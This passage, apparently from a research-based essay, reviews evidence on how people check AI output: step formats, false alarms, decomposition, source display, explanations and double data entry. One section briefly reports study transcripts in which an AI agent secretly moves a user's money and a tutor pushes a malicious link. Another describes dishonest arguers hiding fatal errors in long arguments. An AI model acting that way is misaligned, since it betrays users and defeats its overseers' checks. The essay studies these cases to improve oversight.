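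In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) found that more structure can make checking worse. They showed 50 people solutions in six formats, with one error seeded in some of the solutions. People preferred the formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into sub-problems, but they were better at detecting and locating errors in simple step-by-step reasoning. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms on correct solutions, and people trusted them but were less willing to check them. A team choosing a format should therefore measure error detection and false alarms instead of asking checkers which they prefer.

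### False alarms in long chains

Smaller steps also require more judgments, and each judgment can be a false alarm. If a checker flags 2% of correct steps as wrong, and these mistakes are independent, a fully correct chain of *n* steps passes with no flags with probability 0.98ⁿ.

| Correct steps in the chain | Chance that none is marked wrong |
|---|---|
| 5 | 90% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 100 | 13% |

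For 90% of correct 50-step chains to pass, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.2% per step. Ought's arguments had only about four steps, and the strict rule still rejected 58% of the true claims. Again assuming independence, that implies a false alarm rate of about 19% per step for Ought's judges.

A second checker can reduce false alarms. If a step fails only when two people both mark it, and they make independent mistakes, the false alarm rate per step falls from 2% to 0.04%, and 98% of correct 50-step chains pass. But this rule also catches fewer real errors, because two people who each find 80% of them will agree on only 64%. Real checkers also tend to make the same mistakes, so the second one would remove fewer false alarms than this calculation suggests.

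The harm a false alarm does depends on how the team responds to it. In the 1,000-field table, a 2% false alarm rate means somebody has to recheck about 19 correct fields. In an argument where every step has to hold, one false alarm can lead the team to reject a correct conclusion. It makes sense to recheck a marked step first and reject the conclusion only if the problem is real.

Larger steps would reduce the number of judgments but make each one harder. Ought blamed overly complex steps for eight of its nine wrongly accepted claims, and suggested dividing those steps further. It also tested arguments without the middle layer of sub-claims, and accuracy was 65%, compared with 69% for arguments with that layer. That difference is too small to show which size of step works better.

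### Missing steps

Judging steps one at a time directs people's attention to what the AI system wrote, so they are especially likely to miss what it left out. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI model's explanation of a moral judgment and asked whether it contained an error. Some explanations were sound, and others had an error inserted deliberately.

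People reported an error in 69% of explanations that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those that skipped a critical premise or inference. They also reported errors in 15.5% of sound explanations. With that false alarm rate, d′ is about 1.5 for contradictions and 0.75 for omissions, so people were much worse at telling an incomplete explanation from a sound one. Omissions were also the most common error Park and colleagues found in the unaltered output of six models.

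Moral judgments are a hard test because people can disagree about which premises matter. A missing line in a calculation may be easier to notice. Still, the result agrees with Ought's finding about absent evidence and with Litvak's test of AI reviewers, where the only errors that all the systems missed were deletions.

### Subtasks that lose the question

In the experiments so far, people wrote the steps or the researchers controlled them. In practice, an AI system will often decide how to split the work, and it may leave out the question that matters. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues show how badly this can go in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, including factual searches, long stories, science exams, logic puzzles, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The human answers came from 420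 people without special expertise, and the AI answers from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model now well behind the best.

The researchers first combined human and AI answers without splitting the work. On the 952 test questions, the AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of a few people was right 49.9% of the time. The best combination, which chose between the two answers by comparing how confident the AI and the people were, reached 69.3%. That gain of 0.4 percentage points is about four questions, and a study of this size had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small.

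The combination had little room to improve on the AI alone, because the people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions these were. On the deception transcripts, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues then selected questions on which the AI was least confident and tried two kinds of help. The first showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. But the help mainly led people to accept correct answers and did little to help them catch wrong ones. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly. Where the AI was wrong, it rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance, and people adopted the AI's suggestion 61%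 of the time.

For the second kind of help, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. People had to answer the subtasks with low confidence ratings, about a fifth of the total, and could correct the others. GPT-5-mini then combined the subtask answers into a final answer. The table gives the share of final answers that were right, with the three deception sets combined.

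| Questions | Number | People alone | With subtasks | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual searches | 20 | 45% | 55% | 30% |
| Long stories | 16 | 38% | 63% | 63% |
| Very hard expert questions | 11 | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Logic and language puzzles | 46 | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50% | 8% | 33% |
| Deception | 17 | 53% | 0% | 82% |
| All | 122 | 35% | 30% | 38% |

The groups are small, and the gain on the very hard questions is only two correct answers. The factual searches are the clearest success. They required several facts, such as who served on a council in a certain year, and people could look up each one independently. The result for long stories is weak evidence about human checking, because the AI answered nearly all of those subtasks itself and the final score only matched the AI's own.

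Results on the science questions were worse partly because the participants weren't experts and partly because the problems required considering several constraints together. On some of these questions, the AI answered every subtask with high confidence, sent none to a person, and still reached the wrong conclusion. In some logic puzzles, it translated each statement into formal notation but never created a subtask for the hard part, which was finding a solution that satisfied all the statements.

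Splitting the work failed completely on the deception questions. In one transcript, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorized account. GPT-5-mini divided the case into 14 routine subtasks on topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment verification. None was about whether the agent was acting suspiciously, and GPT-5-mini answered all 14 confidently without sending any to a person. In another, a tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening, and GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks on things like weeds and ground cover.

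People who judged whole transcripts without help got nine of the 17 deception questions right. With subtasks, the score was zero. Guessing yes or no would get about half right, so the subtasks probably no longer addressed the original question, rather than addressing it badly. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) gives the same diagnosis. It describes an open problem of how to identify tasks that can be split usefully and preserve the purpose of the check when splitting them.

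Xu and colleagues tested only one way of splitting questions, so a better one might succeed where theirs failed. Some subtasks will still require judgments that experts disagree about, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that splitting helps even then if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

A dishonest system could write worse subtasks than those from GPT-5-mini, which were not meant to hide anything. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest arguer builds a long, plausible argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Dividing such an argument further may only give the checker more steps to search.

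### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that most difficult problems can be split at all. In a deliberately one-sided 2022 essay, Wentworth argued that ordinary companies already provide the evidence. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows contract law. Wentworth expects them to usually write a worse contract together than an owner who also knows the law, because so much of what each knows doesn't reach the other. Product designers and programmers have the same problem. Companies would profit greatly from a general solution but haven't found one.

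An engineer who agreed with Wentworth gave an example from hardware design. Sometimes the best way to fix a problem with a laser is to change an algorithm, and sometimes the real mistake is that the team misunderstood what the customer needed. People who each understand only their own part would miss this. In the engineer's experience, ten people can design something together because they constantly explain things to each other, but 100 people with a tenth of the time each would fail.

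Wei Dai replied that human organizations work badly largely because their members have different interests, whereas copies of one AI system could share a goal. Wentworth answered that startups of about 20 people who did share a goal still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that developers can refine a way of working together once and then use it with every copy of a model, while a company has to teach it to each employee. He had also predicted that Ought's relay would go badly, though he would have been more optimistic if each player had been given 30 minutes.

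Another reader objected that large companies exist, so dividing work must be worthwhile. Wentworth agreed that some problems split well, as assembly lines show, but the essay was about whether an important problem might contain even one part that people can't split without losing a crucial consideration.

The objection applies mainly to solving problems in pieces, and it is weaker when one system solves the whole problem and people judge the result in pieces. Most fields in the 1,000-field table can be judged separately, even if the clauses of a contract can't. But the lost considerations Wentworth describes resemble the errors that got past Ought's judges and the questions missing from GPT-5-mini's subtasks. For example, a business owner could approve every clause of a contract without knowing that a necessary clause is missing.

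### Making a missing piece visible

A checker is more likely to notice a gap if the artifact has a place where the missing piece should be. A coverage list can create such places by setting out everything the work should contain. For the review of 40 papers, it could have a row for each trial that compared two doses and a column for each outcome that matters to patients, including side effects. The AI system would have to fill each cell with a result, "not reported", or "not checked". A column full of "not checked" would show why the claim about the higher dose doesn't follow. Totals can also reveal gaps. If the summary uses 12 trials, the list should account for the other 28.

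The list of questions has to come from the purpose of the task, because a list that the AI system derives from its own answer will probably have the same gaps as the answer. A person can write the main questions before seeing how the system has split the work. For the agent that moved the money, "Did the agent do anything the user had not authorized?" would have been enough to bring the issue to a checker's attention. Xu and colleagues suggest instructing the AI to check, for each part of a transcript, whether the assistant's behavior fits its stated goal. Alternatively, they suggest showing people the whole conversation with the suspicious passages highlighted, so that they keep the context.

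Ought's results also suggest that somebody should judge whether the parts together support the conclusion, and that critics should be free to say in their own words what is missing, since a quote can't show an omission. If the argument is short, the person judging the parts together could also read it in full, because a judge who sees only one part can't recover context lost in the split.

None of these experiments tested a coverage list or questions written in advance, and both can fail because people also forget things. A team can test its own list by deleting necessary steps from finished work and checking whether reviewers who use the list notice.

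## The case for showing the source next to each claim

Splitting an answer into small claims makes each one easier to judge, but a checker still needs something to judge it against. Someone checking the 1,000-field table, for example, can't tell that a sample size of 184 is wrong. But if the AI system also shows the sentence it took the number from, and that sentence says the researchers screened 184 patients and enrolled 148, the checker can see the mistake in seconds without opening the paper.

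Supporters of this approach want every claim to appear beside the passage, table cell or line of code it came from. The checker can then compare the two on the screen, without having to search for the source or know the subject well enough to suspect an error.

### Forms the source can take

The simplest way to show a source is to link to it. If the link goes to a whole paper, the checker still has to find the relevant sentence. A link to a specific page, like those in Husain's chart tool, leaves much less to search. Quoting the passage removes the search, but the checker then relies on the system to have picked the right passage.

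Each number in a text can be linked to its source. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), the AI model writes a reference to a field in the source data, and a program fills in the value. A reader of a sports report can then trace a score to its cell in a table of several hundred cells. People who checked texts with these references took an average of 1.98 minutes per text, compared with 2.50 minutes without them, and found it took less effort. The program won't mistype a value, but the model can still refer to the wrong field, such as the placebo group's result instead of the treatment group's. If a number is calculated, the reference should lead to the query or formula as well as the data.

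When the output is an edited version of an existing text, such as a contract, a computer can highlight the differences between the two versions.

### Comparing by eye, from memory or by machine

When a claim and its source are side by side, the checker can look back and forth between them. If the source is on another screen, the checker has to remember one while looking at the other. If software computes the difference and marks what changed, the checker only has to decide whether the change matters.

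People are bad at comparing from memory. They often miss large changes in a scene when something briefly interrupts their view, which psychologists call change blindness. In *A Comparison of Change Blindness in Real-World and On-Screen Viewing*, people looked briefly at two similar ancient artifacts, one after the other, and missed the difference about 45% of the time. The rate ranged from 5% for one pair to 83% for another, so the average is a poor guide to how often people will miss any particular difference.

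Poom and Fällmar (2022), in *Spotting the difference between pairs of nearly identical Perlin images*, compared several ways of displaying the same pictures. They made 30 pairs of blurry gray patterns, somewhat like medical scans, and added a faint blob to one pattern in each pair. Thirty people had up to 30 seconds to notice the difference and then mark where it was.

| Display | Differences missed or marked in the wrong place |
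|---|---|
| One above the other | 43% |
| Side by side | 23% |
| Alternating in one place, with a 0.2-second blank between | 19% |
| Alternating in one place, with no blank | 0.3% |

With no blank, the blob flickers, which attracts attention. A blank of a fifth of a second is enough to remove this advantage. Participants saw the version with no blank last, so practice may have helped them, but it is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

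Side-by-side display did no better than alternation with a blank. The difference between 23% and 19% could be chance, and people took about nine seconds to find the blob when the images were side by side, compared with six when they alternated. This makes sense because viewers comparing two images side by side also have to remember a small part of one while they look across to the other, and they have to do so many times.

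Changes are harder to find when more is shown at once. In *On the Factors Causing Processing Difficulty of Multiple-Scene Displays*, people found nearly every change within 100 seconds when they watched one scene, but only about 70% when they watched four at once and 50% when they watched nine.

There is little direct evidence on text. The closest equivalent to these image experiments is *Usable String Matching by Humans through Overlaid Presentation* (2026), by Blanchard, Selker and colleagues, who wanted to know how voters could confirm that an election system had recorded their ballots. They asked 178 volunteers whether two strings of characters were identical. They showed some pairs side by side and overlaid others in red and blue, so that a mismatch produced an odd shape.

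When people compared texts of five characters, they made errors about 4% to 5% of the time, whether the texts were next to each other or overlaid. When they compared short paragraphs of nonsense words in which one character had changed, they failed 40% of the time with the texts next to each other and 31% of the time with the texts overlaid. They also took less than half as long with the overlaid paragraphs. But the gain in accuracy came from changes that were hard to see, such as a 1 in place of an l. For random changes, people did slightly better with the paragraphs next to each other, though this could be chance.

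These results don't transfer easily to AI reports. An AI system usually paraphrases its source, so a reader can't compare the two texts word for word. The nonsense words also had no meaning. In real prose, a wrong word may stand out because of its meaning, or readers may miss it because they know what to expect, as in the proofreading experiments. The effect of position also varied between studies. Placing one image above the other nearly doubled the misses in Poom and Fällmar's study, but Blanchard and colleagues found no clear effect of vertical placement on accuracy. None of these experiments tested whether people find more false claims when the source is beside the claim than when it is a click away.

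It still seems sensible to keep each claim close to its source and to show only a few pairs at once. *DxHF* (2025), a tool for comparing two AI responses, places matching claims opposite each other so that readers don't have to search side-by-side text for the corresponding part. When two items should be identical, such as a quotation and its original, a computer should compare them. People have long checked typed data against paper forms by eye or by reading aloud, but this is unnecessary when both versions are digital.

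A computer can find a changed character with certainty, but judging whether two differently worded sentences mean the same thing requires a model that can be wrong. *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat, 2023) describes a program that highlights differences in meaning between a sentence and its translation. The program scores how similar the two are, deletes matching phrases one pair at a time, and highlights the pair whose deletion raises the score most, with a preference for short phrases. In one example, it should highlight "national anthem" because the French version mentions only a patriotic song.

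Briakou and colleagues tested the highlights on English translations of Portuguese texts. They had reversed the meaning of some translations by changing one or two words, such as "benefits" to "harms". Bilingual people found significantly more of these reversals with the highlights than without them. The highlights made no significant difference for errors such as an invented phrase, perhaps because the extra length already made those easy to notice.

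Some participants complained that many highlights were false, and some worried that relying on them would make people less alert to errors elsewhere. The worry is reasonable, because in an earlier comparison with differences that human annotators had marked, the highlights covered only about 60% of the relevant English words.

### Full articles, passages and AI explanations compared

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested evidence passages more directly. They had 162 people check answers that an AI system had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, a task that resembles the literature review. The system filled in five fields for each article, including the location of the study, the threats to the animal and the main finding. All of its answers were correct, so the researchers also had it write plausible wrong ones. On average,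 30% of the answers people saw were wrong.

The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 54. One group could read and search the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer and its field. The last group saw an explanation written by an AI model. The researchers told this group that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed the model to justify the answer. The model still explained why some of the wrong answers were wrong.

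| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers detected (derived) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Correct answers rejected (derived) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, and all three groups were about equally confident. But the group with AI explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, when only 70% were correct.

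The last two rows follow from the others. Let *d* be the detection rate and *a* the share of correct answers that people accept. Since 70% of answers were correct and 30% were wrong:

accuracy = 0.7*a* + 0.3*d*

acceptance = 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *d*)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes *a*:

*d* = ½ × [(accuracy − acceptance) ÷ 0.3 + 1]

For the AI explanations, (0.808 − 0.865) ÷ 0.3 is −0.19, so *d* is about 0.40. These figures are approximate because the 30% is an average over participants. Irons and colleagues also compared the groups' accuracy on wrong answers alone, and their results fit the derived rates. People given AI explanations did significantly worse than those given the passages (by 1.8 standard deviations) or the full article (by 1.2).

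This gap barely shows in overall accuracy because most of the answers were correct. People with AI explanations accepted about 98% of the correct answers, which nearly made up for the wrong answers they missed. Overall accuracy becomes more misleading as errors become rarer. If the same rates applied to the 1,000-field table, where 30 fields are wrong, people with AI explanations would judge 96% of the fields correctly and people with passages only 84%. But people with explanations would miss 18 of the errors, while people with passages would miss only 6. People with passages would also raise about 154 false alarms, compared with 19 for people with explanations.

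The derived rates also suggest that the passages didn't make errors much easier to recognize. Rough estimates of sensitivity (d′) from group averages are close, at roughly 2.0 for the full article, 1.9 for the passages and 1.8 for the explanations. The criterion did differ. People with explanations needed much stronger evidence before they called an answer wrong, and people with passages needed less. On this reading, the passages saved more than a quarter of the time with little loss of sensitivity, which is useful but less than supporters of the approach hope.

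Lists and summaries were harder to check than single facts. One article reported on a study in Scotland, and the wrong answer placed it in Alberta, which a person could check against a single sentence. The article's main finding was that feeding the predators of the capercaillie, a large grouse, cut nest predation from 53% to 22% and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130%. The wrong answer for the main finding gave a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings. To judge that answer, a person has to check several facts that may be in different paragraphs and decide whether they are the article's main result.

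For simple answers, the kind of support made no clear difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with AI explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but that difference could be chance. People with passages accepted fewer of these answers than people with the full article. Irons and colleagues suspect that people with passages tended to reject an answer when the three paragraphs they were given weren't enough to confirm it. They describe this part of the analysis as exploratory.

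A better explanation might raise the 40%, since the researchers asked for a justification of every answer, right or wrong. The participants were also members of the public with little at stake, and the analysis excluded cases where people had barely opened their sources. In another experiment, Warren and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked people to accept or decline an AI's verdict on factual claims and let them click to reveal two evidence passages. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that summarizes the experiment, 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim and only three opened none. Checking claims was their whole task, though, so a busy employee may click less.

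### Explanations help when people can verify them

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) may explain why a passage and an explanation have such different effects. It argues that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets a person verify the answer. In the paper's main example, an AI system states that there is a way through a maze, and a person has to decide whether that is right. Without help, the person must either trust the system or solve the maze. If the system draws its path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

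Most explanations in the research literature instead describe how the AI reached its answer, for example by listing the factors that most influenced a prediction that someone would reoffend. People can't tell from those factors whether the prediction is right. Fok and Weld conclude that, for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation is faithful to the AI's actual reasoning. An evidence passage found after the answer was written can therefore be as useful to a checker as the one the model used.

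Fok and Weld reviewed 29 experimental tasks to see when a person and an AI together did better than either alone. They judged that the explanations did not allow verification in 24 tasks and did in the other five. The pair did better in only three of the 24, and in those three it also did better when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. In the five tasks where the explanations allowed verification, the pair did better every time. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves after the results were published, and five cases aren't many. Tasks can also be hard to classify. Two of the studies used multiple-choice questions about long texts, and Fok and Weld put one in each group.

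The maze also shows that verification can work in only one direction. A valid path proves that the maze can be solved, but a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that it can't. Similarly, a good passage can confirm a claim, but with a poor passage the reader can't tell whether the claim is false or the system picked the wrong passage. This may be why people in the CSIRO experiment rejected more correct answers when they had passages than when they had the full article.

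Some claims need more than one passage to check. If an AI says which of three exits has the shortest route, Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest route to each exit will help people verify the answer, but that drawing only one route won't help much. Similarly, to check a claim that the high dose of a painkiller works best, a reader needs to see the results for the other doses as well as the high one.

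*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) supports leaving out the AI's opinion. People judged whether statements were factually correct, with different kinds of help from an AI assistant. When the assistant's own judgment was right, people who saw only its evidence and search results were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 61.5% for people without its help. When the assistant was wrong, seeing the evidence did not make people significantly less accurate. No other kind of help achieved both results. The results cover only cases where the AI had low confidence, so they may not hold for errors it makes confidently.

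### Real passages that still mislead

A genuine passage may not support the claim beside it, for example because it is about the right trial but the wrong group of patients. A checker who sees a citation and a relevant-looking paragraph may not read closely enough to notice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) suggests that the presence of evidence can lead people to rely on an answer, whether or not the evidence is valid. The experiment had no condition without citations, so it couldn't establish that the citations were responsible. The paper proposes a better test, in which right and wrong recommendations appear with evidence that supports them, contradicts them, or is only on the same topic, or with no citations.

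An accurate quotation can also leave out text that points the other way. Fok and Weld illustrate this with a film review that opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. An AI classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise, and someone who reads only the highlights would agree. Ought's judges had the same trouble with short quotes. But a highlighted sentence from a trusted biography is enough to confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm, because nothing else in the text is likely to change the answer.

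Finally, a source can only support or contradict a claim that is in the output. If the summary of the painkiller trials never mentions side effects, there is no claim about them to show a source next to. A coverage list addresses this omission better than more citations do.

### Inspecting the source in stages

Designers can answer some of these objections by showing more of the source, but if they show all of it, the checker must again read whole papers. Staged inspection is a compromise in which the checker starts with an overview, opens the evidence for a doubtful item, and goes to the original document if that evidence isn't enough. For a sample size, the stages might be the table cell, the sentence with the number, the surrounding paragraph, and the full paper.

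*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind built for food scientists. It answers questions from a database of facts that a program extracted from more than 155,000 scientific papers. An answer can be wrong because the AI misstates the facts it retrieved, the AI retrieved the wrong facts, or the database misstates a paper. A person checking the answer can start with a summary of the evidence, look at the individual facts and the searches that found them, and then read excerpts from the papers. If a search went wrong, they can correct it and have the AI answer again.

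Lee and colleagues first watched five students use a simpler version of VArify with a chat window and two tables. The students tended to settle on the AI's answer early and trust the tables too much, so VArify now shows the evidence before the answer. Six people with food science experience then tried the new version, and some traced discrepancies back to the evidence or to a faulty search. The study only observed users, so it doesn't show whether inspecting the evidence first helps people catch a larger share of errors.

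It did show how hard it is to notice missing evidence. In one example from the simpler version, a user asks why spinach is good for gout. The system recognizes gout but fails to look up spinach, and the only sign is a table with no row for spinach. A user can notice that gap because the question mentioned spinach. But users have no way to find out that a fact is missing if it is in neither the retrieved evidence nor their own knowledge.

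A system could make such gaps easier to see by listing the terms it failed to find and printing "no supporting passage found" beside a claim instead of the nearest paragraph on the topic. It could also search separately for passages that contradict the claim and show them next to the supporting ones, which would help with cases like the film review. For lists and summaries, the CSIRO results suggest the full document should be easy to open from the start, since a few selected paragraphs may not contain everything the checker needs.

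## The case for doing the work twice and comparing the results

Putting the source next to each claim speeds up each comparison, but a person still has to check all 1,000 fields of the table attentively. Data-entry offices have long had a computer do most of this work through double data entry, also called double-keying. Two people type the same forms without seeing each other's work, the computer lists the fields where they differ, and someone checks only those against the forms. A team can check AI output the same way by having two models, or a model and a person, do the work separately.

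### How double-keying works

Vlaminck, Cools and colleagues (2020), in *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, describe the procedure in four trials of a drug against intestinal worms. Laboratory staff counted worm eggs on microscope slides and wrote the counts on paper forms. At each site, two clerks independently copied the counts into identical spreadsheets, and a program compared the files. The clerks made 28,980 entries, of which 201 differed. For each mismatch, staff went back to the paper form to decide which version was right, a step called adjudication.

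A checker with only one copy has to search for an unknown number of errors in unknown places. If there is a second copy, the computer can point to each field where the two differ, and the checker only has to read what the source has there. People are much better at this, as Shafto's readers were when the errors were marked for them.

A mismatch is also a more reliable sign of an error than a highlight on a doubtful passage. If a field has only one right value and the two entries differ, at least one must be wrong. Double-keying can also catch omissions, which readers usually miss, because a field one worker leaves blank won't match the value the other entered.

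But copying data twice catches only the errors that people make while copying. In the worm trials, a second person recounted the eggs on 450 slides, and on 65 of them (14%) the new count differed from the first by more than the rules allowed. Two clerks who correctly copied a wrong count would have agreed. Correcting the typing errors left the trials' results largely unchanged, but correcting the egg counts on the recounted slides raised the share of Tanzanian children with moderate or heavy hookworm infections from 1.6% to 3.8%. If a faulty scan of a paper turns 148 patients into 143, two AI systems that read the scan will both report 143.

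### Double entry compared with other checks

Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 students to three ways of entering 30 data sheets: typing the data once, typing it once and checking it by eye, or double entry, which means typing it twice and comparing the two versions. Visual checking left about 31 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than typing the data once with no check. Errors left in the data gave two thirds of the visual checkers a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a standard measure of how well the items in a questionnaire agree. Some of these values were off by more than 0.40, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

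In a larger experiment, reported in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) planted errors in 20 data sheets and asked 412 students to find and correct them. The students used double entry, visual checking, reading aloud alone, or reading aloud with a partner. Double entry was again clearly the most accurate method, but it was slow, which is why many researchers don't use it. Reading aloud alone was faster and often more accurate than reading aloud with a partner, but it beat visual checking for only one type of data.

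Whenever an error remained after double entry in this experiment, participants had made the two entries match each other but not the paper, and sometimes they had introduced a new error in the process. The computer's list of mismatches had led them to aim for agreement between the entries, which they could reach without looking at the paper. Barchard and colleagues suggest that a new person should correct the mismatches.

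All of these participants were students, but professional settings can give similar results. Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012), in *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms*, processed questionnaires from 200 hip-replacement patients in Denmark. In 21,608 check-box fields, they found eight errors after single entry, one after double entry and one after optical scanning. The difference between eight and one is statistically significant, but a few errors either way would change the ratio a lot. They also assumed that a field was correct if all three methods gave the same value, and checked the original questionnaire only when the values differed, so they would have missed any error common to all three.

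Double entry did not significantly reduce the error rate in a 1992 comparison from a clinical trial, cited in *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact* (Mauri, Karampoiki and colleagues, 2008). When typists make very few errors, a second entry can remove only a few, and a study needs a great many fields to detect the improvement.

### When an error survives

Suppose the first worker gets a share *p* of *N* fields wrong. After a perfect adjudication, an error remains only if the second worker entered the same wrong value in the same field. If *r* is the chance that the second worker repeats a given error:

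surviving errors = N × p × r

With 10,000 fields and an error rate of 0.3%, the first worker makes 30 errors. If the second worker is equally accurate and errs independently, they have a 0.3% chance of getting each of those 30 fields wrong too, so the expected number of fields that both get wrong is 0.09. The computer still flags such a field if the two wrong values differ. But if the second worker repeats half of the first worker's errors, the computer misses 15 errors.

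| Share of errors that both workers make | Errors that survive | Mismatches to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | About 0 | 60 |
| 10% | 3 | 54 |
| 50% | 15 | 30 |
| 100% | 30 | 0 |

The number of mismatches falls as the workers' errors become more alike, so a short list can mean either that both workers were careful or that they were wrong in the same places. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports mismatches in 0.02% to 2.12% of the variables at four research sites, and a final error rate of 0% after staff corrected them. That 0% is the share of fields in which the two entries still differed, and any error that both typists had made was still in the data.

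Mistakes in settling mismatches matter more than two workers making the same mistake by chance. If the person who settles the 60 mismatches in the top row gets 5% of them wrong, three errors remain, compared with the expected 0.09 from independent workers making the same mistake. The habit Barchard and colleagues observed of making the entries match each other could easily undo much of the benefit of doing the work twice.

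Two people can make the same error because the handwriting is hard to read, the instructions are ambiguous, or they get tired at the same point. Mauri and colleagues had one person enter 6,446 Greek medical questionnaires and checked random samples in four rounds. Across the rounds, 0% to 3.4% of the sampled entries were wrong near the start of the form, compared with 3.6% to 11.7% near the end. Fatigue may not explain the whole gap, because the questions near the end were different and their answers may have been harder to enter. Still, a second worker who goes through the fields in a different order might repeat fewer of the first one's errors.

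### Why the pooled data show only a halving

In *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (2023), Garza, Williams and colleagues pooled error rates from medical studies published between 1978 and 2008. After they removed outliers, 84 papers remained.

| Method | Pooled error rate | Range, errors per 10,000 fields |
|---|---|---|
| Record abstraction | 6.57% | 70 to 2,784 |
| Optical scanning | 0.74% | 2 to 358 |
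| Single entry | 0.29% | 4 to 650 |
| Double entry | 0.14% | 4 to 33 |

According to these figures, double entry only halves the error rate, but the data can't show that typists repeat half of each other's errors. Only eight of the papers included a comparison. The others gave the error rate of one project, so the rates for single and double entry come mostly from different projects with different forms and staff. Counting rules also differ, and Garza and colleagues report that this alone can change an error rate by a factor of two or more. They expect the biases in the papers to make the methods look more alike than they are.

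The measured error rate also depends on what a study counts as an error. Some papers compared the database with the patient's medical record instead of the form the typists copied. If a nurse wrote the wrong blood pressure on the form, a second typist could not have fixed it. Faulty adjudication could also explain some of the remaining errors.

The best single-entry and double-entry projects had the same error rate, four per 10,000 fields, but the worst single-entry project had an error rate about twenty times that of the worst double-entry project. Double entry may therefore mainly protect against very poor typing, although the range of error rates also tends to be narrower when it covers fewer projects.

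In record abstraction, a person reads a patient's records and decides what belongs in each field. Its pooled error rate is more than twenty times that of single entry, a much larger gap than the one between single and double entry. An AI system that fills in a table from 40 papers is doing something closer to abstraction than to typing. To get the benefit of double work, a team would need someone to read each paper a second time, because entering the finished table twice would only check that it was copied accurately.

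A team doesn't have to do all of its work twice, and mismatches between the two versions can show where duplication is worthwhile. *The data management of a phase III efficacy trial* reports that the managers of a vaccine trial in the Philippines reconsidered double data entry after a year because the errors seemed so minor. They kept it after finding that error rates had taken six or seven months to settle and were high on some forms, including those for hospital admissions and serious adverse events. They used single entry for records of children outside the core trial.

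### Estimating the errors that both people missed

Double work can also help a team estimate how many errors are left. Suppose two people separately check the 1,000-field table. Checker A finds 24 errors, checker B finds 20, and 16 of these are the same. B therefore found 16 of A's 24 errors, or two thirds. If B finds two thirds of all errors, then B's 20 errors are two thirds of the total, and the total is 30:

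estimated total = A's finds × B's finds ÷ finds in common = 24 × 20 ÷ 16 = 30

Together they found 24 + 20 − 16 = 28 of an estimated 30 errors, so about two remain. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking and releasing the animals they catch, then counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. If the two checkers had found 14 of the same errors instead of 16, the formula would give a total of about 34 errors, with four still unfound. If they had shared 18, it would give about 27, with fewer than one unfound. The formula also assumes that everything they marked was a real error.

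A more serious problem is that checkers tend to find the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones, as the pooled lists of Panko's student groups showed. Suppose the table also contains ten errors that neither checker could recognize. The three counts would be the same, and the formula would still report two remaining errors when there were twelve. When finds are correlated in this way, the estimate is too low, and it tends to be lower the more alike the checkers think. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, make the same point about statistical methods that infer the error rates of AI models from how often they agree. Most of these methods assume independent errors and become unreliable when models share errors.

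Seeded errors give a useful second estimate of how many errors remain, because this estimate doesn't assume that the checkers err independently. If the estimate is 12 from seeding but two from the overlap, the team has a reason to look for a kind of error that both checkers miss.

### Programs written by separate teams

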